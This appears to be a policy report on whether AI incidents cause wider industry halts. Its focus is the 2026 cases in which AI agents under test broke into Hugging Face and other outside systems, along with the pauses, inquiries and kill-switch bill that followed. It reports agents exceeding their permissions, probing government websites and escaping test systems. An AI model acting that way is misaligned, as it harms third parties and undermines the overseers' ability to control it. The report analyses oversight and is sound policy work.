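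Outsiders could not easily tell which companion chatbot companies were more careful, and several products shared the feature that worried people, which was that they behaved like a friend. The FTC therefore had reason to question several companies at once. It did so through a study rather than an accusation, so the companies had to do some work but could keep offering their chatbots.

The two laws also let careful companies stay in business. The EU's ban applies to a general image generator only if its safeguards are inadequate, so a company with good filters can keep selling while authorities investigate a competitor that lacks them. In Japan, by contrast, even a careful owner's reactor had to stay off until the regulator approved it.

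### Incidents without a wider response

These five cases are famous partly because something followed from them, so they probably exaggerate how often an incident at one AI company affects others. Journalists and researchers rarely write about a chatbot that was withdrawn for giving bad advice but prompted no law. In 2023, for example, an American charity for people with eating disorders withdrew a chatbot that had given users dieting tips, and no general rule followed.

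Two of the five cases here, or 40 per cent, led to a law covering competitors. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, lists well over a thousand incidents. If only these two in a thousand had led to such a law, the rate would be 0.2 per cent. Neither figure is a good estimate, because the five cases are too famous to be typical and the database includes many events too small for anyone to expect a law.

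Private responses can also be missing from the record. A company may delay a product or add a filter after a competitor's accident without announcing it, and a regulator may ask questions by telephone. A fairer test would choose incidents by how much harm they did, before the responses are known, and follow each for at least two years, since California took almost 20 months to pass its law.

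## Did the AI agent incidents of 2026 stop other companies' work?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. An agent is a program that uses an AI model to work through a task in many steps with little supervision. Anthropic, Meta and Google then disclosed that their own models had broken into outside systems during tests. OpenAI and Anthropic each paused some of their own work. By early December, no government had made any AI company stop training or withdraw a model because of these incidents, and no company seems to have stopped work because of another company's incident.

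### The incidents

OpenAI was testing how well its agents could hack. Chris Painter, president of the evaluation group METR, testified that it launched about 10,000 of them and that roughly 700 took part in the break-in (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). As before Three Mile Island, there had been a warning. In late May, an OpenAI team saw an agent doing things it had no permission to do but did not understand the implications, and the tests resumed in July, according to OpenAI's own report, as cited in Stanciuc (2026), *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*.

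Anthropic then checked more than 140,000 of its own test runs and found three incidents in which its models had entered other organizations' systems, according to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*. Meta and Google traced their incidents to tests run with the same outside contractor. In October the European Commission's vice-president Henna Virkkunen listed incidents at all four companies and at independent organizations that test models, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*.

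The known harm was small. The Hugging Face attack did not affect other customers' models or data. Over the summer OpenAI's agents also went beyond their instructions while searching US government websites, but the agencies found no leak of private information. OpenAI has since told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents.

### Whom the responses reached

| Reached | Date | Response | Status in early December |
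|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | August | Slowed its training | Resumed by the end of August |
| OpenAI | 10 September | Senate inquiries | Hearing held on 30 September |
| OpenAI | 20 September | Paused training of its most capable models | Resumed on 1 October |
| OpenAI | 28 September | Press report that it had shelved an October release | Shelved |
| Anthropic | 31 August | Announced a pause in some training and outside tests | Lasted several weeks |
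| Anthropic | 30 November | Postponed its next model | Training due to start in January |
| OpenAI and Anthropic | 14 October | Federal Trade Commission demands for documents | Inquiry continues |
| OpenAI and Anthropic | 6 November | Further questions from the European Commission | Formal proceedings reportedly planned |
| Largest developers | 23 July | "Kill switch" bill in the House | In committee |
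| Largest developers | 29 August | First European Commission requests for information | Companies have replied |
| Six companies | 29 September | White House accord | Voluntary |
| Whole industry | 30 September | Federal Trade Commission inquiry became public | Inquiry continues |

### OpenAI alone

On 18 August OpenAI said it was slowing development while it overhauled its research and training systems, according to Reuters' *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack* (2026). It paused again in September, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. That pause lasted 11 days, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During that time, OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape from its research systems and fixed the flaws they found.

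OpenAI decided when to resume training and told the public more than three weeks later. Earlier in the year, METR and another evaluator, Redwood Research, had reviewed its internal systems and found weaknesses. OpenAI told them it had repaired those that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). A Japanese reactor owner would have had to convince the regulator before restarting.

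OpenAI also shelved a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model did not reliably stay within its authority in internal tests.

Republican Senator Josh Hawley sent OpenAI 16 questions and called it reckless to keep testing after agents had misbehaved. On the same day, Democratic Senator Chris Van Hollen asked the company to let federal cybersecurity agencies assess its models. Both senators addressed only OpenAI, according to ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declined to appear at Hawley's hearing, where senators discussed making all developers pay for damage their systems cause. An advocacy group has sued OpenAI in California, seeking an order to keep the company's agents out of other people's systems. OpenAI says the case has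 no merit.

### Measures for every large lab

Two days after OpenAI disclosed the break-in, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. It would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down (Congressman Ted Lieu, *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH FOR AI*, 2026). The Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown in some emergencies (Roll Call, *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*, 2026).

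Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) describes a bill covering systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and, if the operator offers them to others, earned it at least $500 million in the previous year. Companies would have to report incidents within 15 days, and one that defied an emergency order could pay $20 million a day. But the bill excludes incidents during structured testing and covers only systems on offer to outsiders. The Hugging Face break-in, which prompted the bill, began in a test of an unreleased model, so the bill might not have applied to it.

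Altman, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Elon Musk of xAI and the heads of Google, Meta and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House accord with President Donald Trump. They agreed to measures such as internal and external safety auditors, but nothing obliges them to comply.

A day later, news broke that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was investigating AI companies (Ruberry, 2026, *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*). The inquiry had begun in the summer and covered Anthropic, OpenAI "and other companies", according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* (2026). So far the FTC has sent demands, each more than 50 pages long, only to OpenAI and Anthropic, but third parties should receive some later. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* describes these third parties as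 AI companies, while CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* mentions only "organizations", which could include contractors. The FTC can sue over unfair or deceptive conduct, but companies do not need its permission to train a model.

### The European requests

The European Commission's powers over developers of general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026. On 29 August its AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. In one set, the office asked developers of some of the most advanced models about security, outside testing and monitoring. In another, it asked more than 30 companies about copyright and training data, topics unrelated to the agent incidents.

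In October Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on the Commission's requests about the incidents. On 6 November the AI Office narrowed the inquiry to OpenAI and Anthropic and sent them further questions. Virkkunen said the Commission had received incident reports but lacked an overall picture, and had learned of some cases from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She also said that other companies had had incidents, so the Commission did not choose these two only because they had had them.

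On 4 December Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies in December or January. A spokesperson confirmed only the requests for information. Companies that breach the AI Act can be fined up to 3 per cent of their yearly sales, but lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). The Act largely exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market. A Commission official told Euronews that the exemption ends if a model escapes its test and affects the EU market. If a court rejects that reading, the Commission could do little about the kind of accident that started the inquiry.

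### The new Congress

Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November. In an exit poll, 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Many of them may have been thinking of electricity bills and local building projects, since voters also passed more than 40 ballot measures restricting data centres.

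Lieu wants the kill switch bill passed before the old Congress ends. The FRONTIER Act, another bill, began as a bipartisan proposal to oversee the most advanced models. Its Democratic author, Lori Trahan, is rewriting it to let states keep stricter laws and to require audits when AI systems help build their successors. Her Republican co-author has not agreed to the changes, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

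The Democrats will hold at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats. Overriding a presidential veto takes a two-thirds vote in each house, so if every member voted, the Democrats would need up to 31 Republicans in the House and 11 more votes in the Senate. Trump has said the country will not be "putting on brakes". Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) found no consensus yet on which proposals could become law.

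### Was this contagion?

OpenAI's pauses followed its own incidents, so they were not contagion. Anthropic's pause in August is harder to classify, because OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its old test runs, but it then found breaches of its own and stopped some training. The Meta and Google incidents also point to a shared cause. If one contractor's tests failed for two customers, the companies had something like a shared defect.

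Anthropic's later delay came closest to a stop without an incident. On 30 November Amodei announced that pretraining, the first main stage of training, would begin in January instead of November for the company's next model. He said no safety or security incident had prompted the delay (Mathur, *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*). The company wanted time to protect its models from theft and to improve their alignment with human values. But Anthropic had already had several incidents, and it acted voluntarily. It wants other companies to delay too, and Gangwar (2026), in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*, asked whether any would. None appears to have done so in the days that followed, although a lab could delay a model without announcing it.

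Some labs without incidents may have had to answer questions from the Commission or the FTC, but neither has published a full list of the labs it questioned. If so, OpenAI's accident changed how authorities treated those labs but did not interrupt their work.

### The case that a halt was close, or still is

The industry may have come close to a correlated halt. In August OpenAI and Anthropic both had some training on hold, and Anthropic found its problems only because OpenAI's had prompted it to look. Frontier labs test their models in similar ways and sometimes through the same contractors. One accident could therefore lead them all to search, find similar faults and stop at about the same time, each for a good reason of its own. EDF's corrosion checks stopped French reactors in much this way in 2022.

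Political conditions have also become more favourable to a halt. In a September poll, 64 per cent of Americans said AI was developing too fast. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed pausing advanced development until a federal regulator sets safety rules, much as Japan kept its reactors off until they met new standards. A new group, Irreplaceable, is campaigning to halt all frontier development and has modelled its campaign on the nuclear weapons freeze campaign of the 1980s. After Fukushima, governments moved fastest where someone had already prepared a policy, and Congress now has several drafts that it did not have in July.

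Of the proposals described here, however, only Sanders's would halt the industry, and it would need the signature of a president who opposes much weaker measures. The kill switch bill would let the government shut down a particular system in an emergency, while competing systems kept running.

### The case that nothing could have stopped them all

The other reading is that three obstacles prevented a general halt. One is competition, because a lab that stops alone falls behind. Amodei called six weeks a substantial delay, since the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. OpenAI still paused twice and Anthropic still delayed its model, but all these stops were short.

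National rivalry is another obstacle to a pause. "If we pause, we're not going to see China pause," Senator Joni Ernst said at Hawley's hearing. Senator Ruben Gallego doubted that China, which restricts the internet so tightly, would let AI agents operate unchecked. Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in September to share information about AI dangers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026), but that is far from an agreement to pause together.

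The lack of a licensing regulator seems the most important of the three in the United States. Japan could keep all its reactors shut down by withholding permission to restart, but an American lab needs no permission to begin training. Amodei has proposed that companies assess the risks before each new training run and that regulators have the power to block the run. That power would let governments stop dangerous models, but also hold up every lab at once after an accident at one.

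Europe already has some of this power. The AI Act lets the Commission ask a provider to restrict a model or withdraw it from the EU market, but so far it has only asked questions. It may be cautious because of legal doubts or the risk of a dispute with Trump, who accuses the EU of using its technology laws against American companies.

The small scale of the harm may explain as much as any of these obstacles. Nobody lost a home or had to evacuate, and most people never noticed the break-ins. The year's events are therefore weak evidence of what governments would do after an AI accident that killed people or cut off a city's electricity.

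### Who gains from the rules?

Leading labs asked for some of these measures themselves, and critics suspect the labs hope to burden their rivals. In Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute Europe warns against letting them form a "safety cartel". The China specialist Kristy Loke finds the timing of the labs' calls to slow down suspicious, because they are losing business to cheaper Chinese models that anyone can download. A Mozilla report in September put such open models only about four months behind the best closed American ones.

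AI companies compete for the same customers, unlike the reactor owners who agreed to police one another after Three Mile Island. An agreement among AI companies to slow down could also protect their market shares, because the leaders would stay ahead if every lab slowed by the same amount. Testing and audits take a larger share of a small company's income than of a large one's.

The objection fits some measures better than others. OpenAI reportedly supports tighter limits on China's access to advanced chips, which would burden its Chinese competitors directly. The kill switch bill would do nearly the opposite, because a developer that gives its model away would rarely earn $500 million from it in a year. The FTC's demands and the Commission's latest questions have gone only to OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic could lose customers by delaying if no other company follows, although six weeks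 is a small sacrifice if it helps persuade lawmakers to slow everyone.

Von Thun and Loke both believe that the companies' worries about safety are at least partly sincere. Von Thun objects to letting the companies write the rules.
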